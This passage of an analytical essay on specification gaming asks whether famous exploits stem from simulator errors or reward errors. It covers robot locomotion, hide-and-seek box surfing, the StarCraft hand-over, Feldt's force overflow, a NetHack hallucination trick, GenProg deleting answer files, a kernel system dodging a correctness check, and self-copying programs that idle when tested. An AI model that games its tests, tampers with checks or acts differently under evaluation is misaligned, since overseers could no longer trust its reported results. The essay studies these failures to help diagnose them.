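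Penalties used in practice can also rule out useful movements. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to place their feet at chosen points, penalises foot speeds above 1.75 m/s during walking. This discourages hasty movements that might not transfer, but a robot might need to move a foot faster to catch itself after a stumble. The style reward has a milder drawback, which is that the robot moves slightly slower than commanded. At a commanded 1.2 m/s, Escontrela and colleagues' robot moved at 1.11 m/s, while the vibrating one reached 1.22 m/s.

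A penalty also fails if it targets the wrong movement. The reward that led the Go1 to fall on its face already had terms against jerky actions and rotation, but these didn't prevent dragging, which can be smooth. By contrast, when Ma and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube, they knew that their simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds, so they told the language model to aim for only 0.25 radians per second. In the resulting reward, the credit for rotation levels off above that speed. A false reading of 100 radians per second earns 1.25, compared with 0.78 for a true reading of 1.

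Finally, the simulator is still wrong, so the gaming can return when the task changes. If the designers in the invented example later double the points for distance but keep the penalty weight at 1, walking scores 19, leaping 20 and the glitch launch 25. They would then have to retune the penalty, which would not be necessary if they had corrected the simulated floor.

Some of these terms would be worth keeping even in a perfect simulator, because designers usually want robots to save energy and avoid wearing out their gears. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) explains unusually clearly why each term is included. It notes, for example, that a real robot cannot move too quickly, and it identifies two penalties meant to discourage the policy from exploiting the simulator's physics. Without such explanations, a long list of penalties could reflect many flaws in either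 the original reward or the simulator.

### Training in many versions of the physics

Engineers can also change the simulated world without making it more accurate. In domain randomisation, the program varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training, and the agent tries to maximise its average return across these variations. This counts as a simulator repair here because it changes the simulated world and leaves the reward unchanged.

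Suppose a trick scores 20 in a fifth of the randomised versions of the simulator and 0 in the rest. Its average is 4, so walking, which scores 10 in every version, does better. If the trick works in every version, its average stays at 20 and randomisation does not help. Escontrela and colleagues randomised friction, the robot's mass and its motor strength, and gave it random pushes. They describe this as part of their general set-up, so the vibrating policy presumably trained with it too. If so, varying these properties did not remove whatever made vibration score well. They did not report a comparison without randomisation.

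Ma and colleagues varied the simulator's physical properties during training, using the reward with safety terms. To choose the range for each property, they first changed one property at a time and noted the values at which an already trained policy still succeeded. The language model then picked narrower ranges within these limits.

| Safety instructions for the reward | Randomised physics | Real speed (m/s) |
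|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0 |
| Yes | No | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Yes | Yes, average over 16 sets of ranges | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes, best of the 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 |
| No | Yes | Not reported |

The average of 1.66 is the fairer figure to compare with 1.21, because Ma and colleagues identified the best set by testing all 16 on the robot. Testing the missing combination would have helped diagnose the exploit. If randomisation alone had stopped the robot from dragging its hip, the exploit would have depended on a narrow range of physical values. If the robot had still dragged its hip and fallen, the reward terms would have had an effect that randomisation could not produce. Without that test, the published results do not show how much of the improvement from 0 to 1.66 required a change to the reward.

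Badly chosen randomisation can be worse than none. When the language model had no information about suitable ranges, the robot's average real-world speed fell to 0.09 m/s. Of the 16 policies, 15 moved so dangerously that Ma and colleagues scored them as zero, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. Drawing ranges at random from within the tested limits gave 0.98 m/s, also below the result without randomisation. Using the full tested limits gave 1.43 m/s, but the robot exerted more force than it needed.

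A similar trade-off arises when engineers randomise what the robot perceives. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, observe that adding large random errors to a robot's map of the ground makes its controller robust but cautious, so it tends to struggle where it needs great agility or precise footholds.

Randomisation may still help when no version of the simulator is right. Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator treated the ball as rigid, although the real one was bouncy and deformable. They varied the simulated ball's mass, friction and bounciness. The robot stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held a strap to keep it within a small area. In the simulator it lasted 10.7 seconds, under a wide range of physical conditions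 and disturbances. They did not test a policy trained without randomisation, so it is unknown how much randomisation contributed.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

A more direct repair is to measure the robot and correct the simulator. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, argue that walking robots need such complicated rewards partly because simulators model their motors inaccurately. They say designers see a policy misbehave on the real robot, adjust the reward to compensate, and repeat this many times without a clear structure.

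Their method starts with the robot hanging in the air. Its joints swing back and forth at gradually increasing frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds while a computer records their positions. The program then replays the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different settings, and searches for the settings that minimise

average of (real joint position − simulated joint position)².

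The method adjusts each joint's inertia, damping, friction and position offset, and fits one time delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints therefore has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 settings. The search takes between 10 and 24 hours.

After this fitting, Bjelonic and colleagues used only four reward terms, while many earlier controllers had more than ten. The terms covered matching the commanded speed, using little energy, avoiding collisions and putting the feet down gently. They varied ground friction and pushed the simulated robot, but did not randomise the robot's own dynamics. The resulting policies worked on the real robots without further training.

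This is good evidence that four terms can be enough in a well-fitted simulator. It does not show that the fitting made the other terms unnecessary, because the same four might also have worked in a cruder simulator. An experiment by Bjelonic and colleagues on the ANYmal robot addresses this. They trained one policy with no special motor model, one with a neural network that imitated the motors, and one with their fitted settings. All three had the same rewards and no randomised dynamics, so any difference between them on the real robot would come from the simulator. Repeating the experiment with a longer list of penalties would show how far those penalties compensate for a poor motor model.

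They also report that ANYmal's total cost of transport was 32% lower than with earlier methods. This figure is less useful for separating the effects of the two repairs because the new reward includes a detailed energy term, so the better simulator, the better energy reward, or both could have saved power.

Fitting corrects the simulator only where there are measurements. The recordings contain no contact with the ground, and ANYmal's joints swung no faster than twice a second. A policy that vibrated its feet against the floor, as Escontrela and colleagues' did, would be moving far outside that range. The penalties for energy use and hard footfalls probably help keep the policy within it, so even this short reward may still guard against errors in the physics. The fitted numbers can also absorb other errors. For one joint of a robot called Tytan, the fitting program set the inertia to about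 four times what the motor and its control software would account for, which could make the simulator less reliable for movements unlike the recorded ones.

Recent projects still combine the two kinds of repair. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the torques at a humanoid's joints during training to prepare it for motors and ground contact that the simulator models badly. Its reward also penalises landings that exceed 1,100 newtons. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which tested a four-legged robot in reality, uses at least eight penalties, including ones for slipping feet, high torque and abrupt changes in action.

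## Hide-and-seek and StarCraft: when the repair decides the label

A penalty can stop a walking robot from exploiting bad physics, so we cannot tell what was wrong from the repair a team chose. Some authors nevertheless classify a case as a reward problem or an environment problem by how it was repaired. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment and an early StarCraft II experiment are good tests of this practice because, in both, designers could often stop the same behaviour in more than one way.

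### The rules of the game

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The MuJoCo physics engine calculated the motion. An agent moved by applying a horizontal force to itself. It could also grab a nearby object, or lock one in place so the other team could not move it.

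A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earn 1 if all of them are hidden and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents also receive −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The reward gave no credit for touching boxes or ramps, because Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy.

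### Running away behind a shield

The first versions of the arena had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backward forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won.

This tactic would work even with accurate physics. On an endless real field, a child with a head start could run off behind a large sheet of cardboard, and pursuers who were no faster could not get around it. The game lacked a limit on where hiders could go. Designers can put that limit in the dynamics, like a fence around a playing field, or in the scoring, like a rule that anyone who goes past the last tree is out.

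OpenAI used both walls and a penalty for leaving. Dharna and colleagues say that the walls came first and that the penalty was "presumably" a backup. Packt Hub, a technology news site, summarizes OpenAI's findings differently. It says that without an explicit penalty, hiders learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run endlessly. The box in this account and the wall in the other may be the same kind of object, since at least three boxes in every arena were elongated. "Always" and "in rare cases" are harder to reconcile, although they may describe different versions of the arena. Baker and colleagues also varied whether an arena had exterior walls, and in any arena without them the penalty would have been the only barrier.

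How well the penalty works depends on how often the program applies it, which the paper does not specify. A hider that stays hidden for all 144 scored steps earns 144. If leaving the arena costs 10 once, running away still earns 134, so the hiders have every reason to continue. If it costs 10 at every step, running away earns

144 × (1 − 10) = −1,296,

which is far worse than the −144 for standing in full view all game.

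The layout of the arena also affected whether hiders ran. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and used one agent on each side, only two stages of strategy emerged, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. With walls, teams of the same size went through all six stages. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to less variety in training without walls. Another possible reason is that hiders often built shelters against walls, so removing the walls made building harder and running more attractive.

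A related game shows how agents can adapt to a boundary penalty. The hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes. The hiders normally lost a point for going too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. They learned the trap in about 70 billion samples of experience with this penalty, 35 billion without it, and 140 billion when it also applied during the preparation phase. In the last case, they learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. The penalty was meant to keep the hiders near the food, so the trap does not show that it failed, but it changed how they carried out the tactic and how long they took to learn it.

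### Ramps pushed through the wall

Adding walls made another exploit possible. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* says that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it evidently did not always prevent ramps from passing through them.

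The ramp may have sunk into the walls before the engine responded, much as the creatures that shed their cells sank into the ground. In a corner, two walls push back at once while the hider pushes from behind, so the engine could have moved the ramp out on the wrong side. OpenAI attributes the trick to contact physics but doesn't describe the calculation, so this explanation is only plausible. Replaying the push with a smaller time step would help to test it.

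This is dynamics exploitation. The reward is sound, because hiders who get rid of a ramp really are harder to find in the simulator. With solid walls, the same push would leave the ramp in the corner, where a seeker could fetch it.

Baker and colleagues do not report correcting the contact calculation, but in a simpler version of the arena they penalised agents for taking an object outside. They do not say whether the ramps were the reason. The penalty would discourage the trick without correcting the physics, so anyone who classified the exploit by that repair would mistake a simulator error for a reward error.

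Packt Hub also describes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. This is harder to diagnose, since a real runner can also gain height from a ramp. An object that reaches the ramp at speed *v* and receives no further push can rise by at most *v*²/(2*g*), or about 1.3 metres at 5 metres per second. A seeker may keep pushing as it climbs, so an engineer would have to add the energy from that push. Any height beyond what the total energy allows would be due to a simulation error.

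### Surfing on boxes

After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to use the locked ramps. A seeker dragged a box to a ramp and climbed the ramp onto the box. It then gripped the box and applied the usual movement force to itself, and the box carried it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues call this "box surfing".

This way of moving agents is a harmless shortcut when they are on the ground. A real runner pushes backward on the ground, but the ground is too heavy to move noticeably, so a program can leave out that push and still get the right motion. Leaving it out matters much more when the agent is on top of a box. A real rider's legs would push the box backward as hard as they pushed the rider forward, and because the rider is holding the box, the two pushes would cancel. Similarly, a person sitting on a chair can shift it across the floor by jerking back and forth but can't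 make it glide.

As an invented example, suppose the rider and the box each have a mass of 20 kilograms, the movement force is 200 newtons, and friction with the floor can resist up to 120 newtons. If the program includes the backward push, the rider's forces on the pair add up to 0 and the box stays where it is. If the program leaves it out, 80 newtons remain after friction, and the pair accelerates at 80/40 = 2 m/s².

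MuJoCo may not have made any error here. The environment's rules applied a force to the agent, and MuJoCo calculated the effect. A smaller time step or a more accurate engine would therefore not stop the surfing if the movement rule stayed the same. OpenAI's post about the experiment, *Emergent tool use*, distinguishes between agents that exploit "the environment you build" and agents that exploit the physics engine, and surfing fits the first description. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, although they also quote OpenAI's explanation that it results from how the agents move.

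Baker and colleagues report no repair. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

The designers could have stopped the surfing by changing the environment, either by applying an equal backward force to whatever an agent was standing on or by preventing agents from gripping a box beneath them. They could also have changed the reward by deducting points whenever a seeker was off the ground, but this would have discouraged seekers from climbing ramps, the kind of tool use the experiment was meant to produce.

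### StarCraft agents that handed over control

The StarCraft battles in which agents let enemy shields recharge also produced an exploit at a boundary. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without extra rewards for damage, the reward was rising, so the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the program let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and won for them.

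In the shield exploit, the return rose while the win rate fell, which was a warning sign. That sign would have been missing here because the agents' side really was winning more battles. The designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

Foerster does not give win rates, so the percentages in the table below are invented. They compare agents that walk out with half-trained agents that fight. The designers want the agents to win by themselves, in battles without a hand-over.

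| Policy | All wins, hand-over possible | Agents' own wins, hand-over possible | All wins, no hand-over | Agents' own wins, no hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Walking out | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking out has the same pattern as glitch circling in the first worked example. It earns more reward than fighting only if the hand-over exists and the reward counts the built-in player's wins. Either repair would make fighting the better policy, so cross-evaluation does not single out the reward or the dynamics as the cause.

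The two repairs still differ in practice. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for fighting and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for walking out. A penalty for leaving would have to be greater than 0.8 to make fighting the better choice. It might also make agents reluctant to retreat near the edge, which can be a good tactic for units that shoot from a distance. Changing the boundary logic avoids both problems, so it was probably the better repair. But a repair can be better because it is simpler or has fewer side effects, and we can't infer from either advantage whether the fault was in the simulator or the reward.

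### Classifying cases by their repair

Dharna and colleagues define two overlapping categories by the fault involved, flawed rewards and environments with bugs or missing constraints. In difficult cases, however, they decide by the repair. They classify the StarCraft hand-over as an environment case but say they would have classified it as a reward case if the designers had penalised the hand-over. They also say running away in hide-and-seek could easily have gone in the reward category, but they put it in the environment category because OpenAI changed both the reward and the environment.

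Suppose two teams discovered the hand-over in identical copies of the StarCraft program, and one added a penalty while the other changed the boundary logic. This method would assign the two cases different causes, even though the agents had learned the same behaviour from the same reward and the same rules. It also can't classify box surfing, which nobody is reported to have repaired, and it provides no basis for counting a case with both repairs as an environment case.

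Dharna and colleagues do not apply the method everywhere. They classify the robot hand that blocked the camera by its fault, counting it as a reward case even though its designers added visual cues and kept human judgments as the reward. This is reasonable, because the agent was misleading the people who judged it.

The environment category is also broader than dynamics exploitation. It includes a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained without the rule that normally ends a run when the robot falls. The humanoid dropped to the ground and slid on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. A real robot might do this too, so this example does not show that the simulated physics was wrong.

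Another weakness of classifying by repair is that teams tend to repair whatever they can easily change. Adding a penalty to the reward may take one line of code, while fixing the contact calculation means changing a physics engine that somebody else wrote. Classifying cases this way could therefore overstate how often reward errors are the cause.

Recording the repair is still useful because other designers can learn from what worked. A cross-evaluation takes more work, and none of the accounts of these four exploits includes one, so the last column of this table is based on how each exploit works.

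| Exploit | Classification by repair | Probable result of cross-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Running away | Both reward and environment | Reward misspecification if the target is an open field; one exploit that needs both faults if it is a walled arena |
| Ramp through the wall | None in the main game | Dynamics exploitation |
| Box surfing | None | Depends on what the agents represent |
| StarCraft hand-over | Environment | One exploit that needs both faults |

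For running away, the intended objective in the table is to hide inside the arena.

### When the simulated world has no real counterpart

Cross-evaluation cannot classify every case in the table because OpenAI was not preparing the hide-and-seek agents for a particular real setting. But Baker and colleagues wanted "physically grounded" behaviour, so ordinary mechanics can serve as a partial standard. That standard rules out a ramp that passes through a solid wall, but it does not determine how large the arena should be or how the agents should move.

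In the simulator, the agents are spheres, and nothing specifies where their movement force comes from. If a sphere represents a person or a wheeled robot, the dynamics are wrong, because neither could surf on a box in reality. If it represents a small vehicle driven by a fan, surfing could be realistic, because the fan pushes against the air and could move both the vehicle and the box beneath it. *Ready or Not*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that engineers could program rescue robots as seekers. They would have to decide how such a robot moved, and that decision would determine whether surfing was an error.

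A physically impossible action is not necessarily an exploit either. An agent can lock a box in place with a single command, and only its own team can unlock it. Real boxes do not work like this, but Baker and colleagues deliberately gave the agents this ability and do not treat it as an error. When a simulated world has no real counterpart, its rules are wrong only if they differ from the rules its designers meant to write.

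It can be hard to tell afterwards what those rules were. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as one of six stages of strategy that show how much agents can learn from competition. Later in the paper, they list it as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies and call such behaviours "unwanted". Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but that it was exciting when it happened.

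If the designers wanted agents to find inventive uses for objects, surfing was a success and nothing needed repair. Dharna and colleagues believe the designers wanted strategies that a person might try and that didn't rely on flaws in the physics. In that case, the movement rule was wrong. Running more simulated games could not show which interpretation is right. The designers would have to say which interactions they meant to allow, and their answer would be more convincing if they had written it down before they saw the agents surf.

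## When the score rests on a false reading

Box surfing was hard to classify because nobody could be sure what the designers wanted. In the cases below, the designers' wishes are clear and the reward formula looks reasonable, but there is a problem with the formula's inputs.

A program cannot apply a reward formula to the world directly. It applies the formula to readings, such as a force that a simulator has calculated or a list of items that a player is carrying:

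score = formula(reading), where the reading is supposed to reflect the true state.

A sound formula can give an excellent score to a disastrous outcome if the reading it uses is false. These cases are still either simulator errors or reward errors. The error is in the simulator if it calculated the wrong quantity, and in the reward if simulated events followed the right rules but the scoring code relied on a poor indicator of what had happened.

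### An enormous force recorded as zero

In 1997, Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used artificial evolution to write programs that stop landing aircraft. The aircraft catches a cable attached to tape on two drums, and brakes on the drums slow it down. In the task described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the program sets the brake pressure for the next 10 metres of cable each time 10 metres have run out. It has to handle aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes that arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second.

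A simulator calculated each landing, and the scoring code added penalties if

- the aircraft ran past 335 metres
- the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons (kN)
- the pilot's deceleration exceeded 2.8 g
- the force on the hook exceeded what the aircraft's structure could bear.

A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero. This is a fair translation of what an airfield wants.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Feldt co-wrote, describes how the simulator misled the search. It sets the landings on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's own papers describe a runway. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When the hook caught the cable, some programs produced a force too large for the computer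 to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000.

Suppose the simulator stores the force in whole kilonewtons and can hold only numbers from 0 to 1,023. These limits are invented.

| Force on the cable (kN) | Force recorded (kN) | Penalty for exceeding 360 kN |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | No |
| 700 | 700 | Yes |
| 1,024 | 0 | No |
| 1,100 | 76 | No |
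| 1,400 | 376 | Yes |

A program that brakes a little too hard receives a penalty, but one that brakes hard enough to tear the aircraft apart may receive none. The anecdote's title gives the cause as a "floating point overflow", but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow. A rollover to zero suggests that the simulator stored or converted the force as a whole number at some point.

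The evolved program called for extreme brake pressure, which should have produced an enormous force, but the simulator recorded none. The scoring code then correctly calculated a total penalty near zero for a landing with no force on the cable, the hook or the pilot.

A stricter formula would not have helped. In his 1998 experiments, Feldt set the maximum penalty for excessive deceleration at 1,000 in some runs and 2,000 in others, but neither penalty applies to a recorded force of zero. Lowering the limit from 2.8 g to 1 g would not have changed that. On a real runway, the same formula would use the true force and impose the full penalty, so cross-evaluation would show dynamics exploitation.

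It is unclear how the false zero affected the aircraft's motion. If the simulator had also used it to calculate that motion, the aircraft would not have slowed down, and the penalty for running past 335 metres should have applied. Perhaps the rollover affected only part of each landing, or only the number that reached the scoring code. Either way, the fix is to correct the force calculation.

A simple calculation would have shown that the reading was false. An aircraft that arrives at speed *v* and stops within a distance *d* must have an average deceleration of at least *v*²/(2*d*), whatever its controller does. At 100 metres per second and 335 metres, this is 14.9 m/s², or about 1.5 g, so a record that shows such an aircraft stopping with hardly any force must be wrong.

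Feldt's 1998 results look much more like those of a hard problem. The best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609. He warned that the evaluation environment had to be free of errors, because it evaluated every program and was therefore "a single point of failure".

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, reports that none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the limit on cable force, and suggests that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Given the earlier overflow, an engineer would want to check the recorded forces before buying one. The result could well be genuine. The most energetic aircraft in the tests carried 88.1 million joules, so stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kN, comfortably below the 360 kN limit. But the peak force is higher than the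 average, and an overflow would hide a peak that exceeded the limit.

### A tool in the inventory and an Oracle on the screen

OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse. It learned first by imitating people in online videos and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining useful items.

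According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a glitch in the game's recipe menu that made an item appear in its inventory without using up any materials. The item was useless and the game did not count it as crafted, but the reward code counted it as obtained. For example, the agent was rewarded for a phantom crafting table that it could not use to make a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools. OpenAI's researchers thought this was the main reason training stalled.

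Feldt's simulator miscalculated a force that real physics would have produced, but this agent was playing Minecraft itself, so the target setting contains the same glitch and the dynamics are right. The error was in the reward, which counted an item's appearance in the inventory as evidence that the agent had made it. The reward could have relied on the game's crafting events for crafted items, but it would still need other evidence for items that players dig up, such as diamonds.

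A second version of the agent, with extra practice at imitating the first few minutes of human games, ignored the phantom items. An invented example suggests why. Suppose that a crafting table earns 1 point, whether real or phantom, and that a real one can lead to tools and ores worth another 20. If an unskilled agent gets that far in 1% of its games, a real table is worth 1.2 points on average, hardly more than a phantom, and takes much more work to get. If a skilled agent gets that far in half its games, a real table is worth 11. The skilled agent has good reason to ignore the phantom, even though the reward code still contains the error. Normal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reward's readings are accurate.

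In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, a more capable agent found a false reading that earlier ones had missed. Klissarov and colleagues wanted an agent to reach the Oracle, a character located somewhere on levels 4 to 9. Finding her requires fighting, planning and staying alive for a long time. They guided the agent with a reward model trained on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The agent recorded success in 40% of runs, far more than previous methods.

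Dharna and colleagues explain that the agent achieved this without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which caused hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees every monster as a random creature that changes at each step, although the monsters stay the same. The code checked for success by looking for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so the agent only had to stay near a monster until it happened to look like the Oracle.

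Patience makes this trick surprisingly reliable. Suppose that the game chooses among 400 creatures with equal probability and that one monster stays beside the agent. The chance of at least one false Oracle in *n* steps is

1 − (399/400)^*n*,

which is 22% after 100 steps and 92% after 1,000. The success check had to be wrong only once, like the video classifiers that accept a whole run because of a single frame.

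Hallucination is an ordinary rule of NetHack, like the returning targets in CoastRunners, so the simulator needs no repair. The designers could have required the agent to be on level 4 or below, but it might then have carried its meal down there and eaten it. The best repair is to check the neighbouring monster's true identity, which the game's program must store to run.

Another NetHack result shows how a false reading differs from a bad formula. In a 2021 competition, the goal was to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it, but many agents trained on the game's score stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. The monsters really died, and the game counted the points correctly. The formula gave too much credit for killing them, so a better way to identify monsters would not have helped. In the Oracle case, by contrast, raising the reward would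 only have made hallucinating more attractive.

### A circuit that picked up a radio signal

False readings also occur without a simulator. Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits on real hardware and scored each one by measuring its output. They wanted a steady 25-kilohertz signal, and they made the task harder by leaving out capacitors, which engineers would normally use to set the frequency.

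One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers looked at its output on an oscilloscope, the frequency was fluctuating rapidly. Dharna and colleagues recount that the circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory.

The scoring equipment had sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the intended frequency, and the signal seemed steady enough over that time. The physics could not have been wrong, because the circuit was real. Moving the computers out of the laboratory would have silenced this particular circuit, but the equipment could still have mistaken another unsteady signal for a steady one. A longer sample addresses the fault more directly. The formula also needed attention, because it gave some credit for any output, including noise. The researchers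 had included this credit to give evolution somewhere to start.

### Programs that pass without working

When an AI system writes software, the world it acts in is a test harness, a program that runs the new code, checks its output and often measures its speed. A harness can give a false reading because its tests are incomplete, it times the wrong thing, or the code can interfere with the environment it runs in.

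All three problems affected GenProg, an older system that repairs faulty programs by artificial evolution instead of with a language model. It favours candidates that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how researchers used it to repair a program that sorts numbers. A correct sorting program returns all the numbers in order, but the tests checked only the order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

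In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop faulty programs from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. The processor-time measurement was accurate, but it could not show that these programs never finished. The test harness also needed a limit on elapsed time.

The third case involved the execution environment. The harness compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the harness gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The other programs then received perfect scores too, so a researcher who examined only one of those others might never have found the reason. Like glitch circling, the exploit needed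 two weaknesses, so either protecting the files or treating a missing file as a failed test would have stopped it. A careful engineer would still do both, since either weakness could contribute to another false result.

Systems that optimise code for speed depend on at least two readings. They often write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. The harness checks whether a kernel's output matches that of a trusted reference program, and it measures how long the kernel takes:

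speedup = reference program's time / kernel's time.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels. After outside users questioned some of its results, Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

A faulty correctness check can make a broken program look very fast. Suppose that the reference program takes 10 milliseconds and a correct new kernel takes 5, for a speedup of 2. Another kernel leaves out most of the work and takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the harness wrongly accepts its output, its speedup is 100. Both times are accurate, so a more precise timer would not help, and the engineer needs to repair the correctness check.

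Conversely, the output may be correct while the measured time is far too short. A graphics processor works separately from the main processor that gives it instructions, so a badly placed timer may stop before the kernel has finished. Further tests of the output would not reveal this problem.

### Language models as the measuring instrument

Some harnesses use a second language model to judge the first one's work. Pourcel and colleagues built such a system, ACES, to create a varied collection of programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model added comments listing skills its code did not use, such as searching through tree structures. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the collection seemed far more varied than it was.

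Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying, but there may be a simpler explanation. The system told the first model which skills each puzzle should require, and the comments may just have repeated this request. Pourcel and colleagues' repair works in either case, because they showed the second model only the code, so its labels had to depend on what the code did.

Hiding the comments would not have helped with Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts to which a language model gives unsafe answers. Its first version scored each prompt by the probability, according to a classifier, that the answer was unsafe. Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe. The system's collection of prompts filled up with attacks that did not work. The researchers replaced the classifier's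 score with a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

Both judges read text that the optimisation process could change. In ACES the misleading part was easy to separate from the rest, but in Rainbow Teaming the misleading text was also what the researchers wanted to test, so they had to change how the judge worked and not just its input.

Even an accurate test can mislead if a program behaves differently during the test. Charles Ofria studied small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

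Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Some programs then performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population, where the programs lived, and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

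### Recording the state, the reading and the score

*Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) uses three terms from the study of reliable computer systems. A fault is the underlying defect, such as code that cannot store a large force. An error is the wrong value that the defect produces inside the system, such as a recorded force of zero. A failure occurs when the error affects what the system delivers to its users. In these terms, a strange score is a failure, and the fault that caused it may be several steps earlier.

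To find a false reading, an engineer should keep three separate records of every suspicious run: the state, each reading exactly as the scoring code received it, and the resulting score. The state is what happened in the simulator, game or harness, such as an aircraft's position and speed, a monster's true identity or a program's complete output.

The engineer then checks the records in that order and stops at the first one that is wrong:

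1. Could this sequence of states occur in the target setting? If it could not, the simulator needs repair.
2. Does each reading agree with the state? If not, the engineer has to trace where the value changed. The simulator may have miscalculated it, or the reward code may have relied on misleading evidence.
3. Does the score reflect what the designers wanted, given accurate readings? If not, the formula needs repair, or it needs a reading that nobody thought to take.

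The record of the state must not depend on the calculation under suspicion. If Feldt had saved the simulator's force, his record would have contained the same false zero as the reading, and comparing the two would not have revealed the error. He would have needed to recalculate the force from the aircraft's mass and loss of speed. When people give the score, as they did for the robot hand that blocked the camera, the reading is the image they saw, and the engineer needs a view from another angle.

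The third check would catch a telescope or camera design that Gagné and colleagues evolved. It outperformed the best earlier solutions by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The account gives no reason to doubt the optical calculations. The specifications set no limit on thickness, so the designers had to add one.

After each repair, the engineer has to run the search again and repeat the checks. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to look for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, and the physicists' model assigned this impossible arrangement a very low energy. Low energy was the right goal, but the model had miscalculated the energy. The physicists patched the model to keep the atoms apart, and the next search found a low-energy arrangement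 that broke a different law of physics.

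## How often famous cases are credited to the wrong cause

No published study appears to measure how often people blame the reward for a simulator error, or the simulator for a reward error, though three papers from 2026 come close. Such a study would need cases with known causes and a record of how people explained them.

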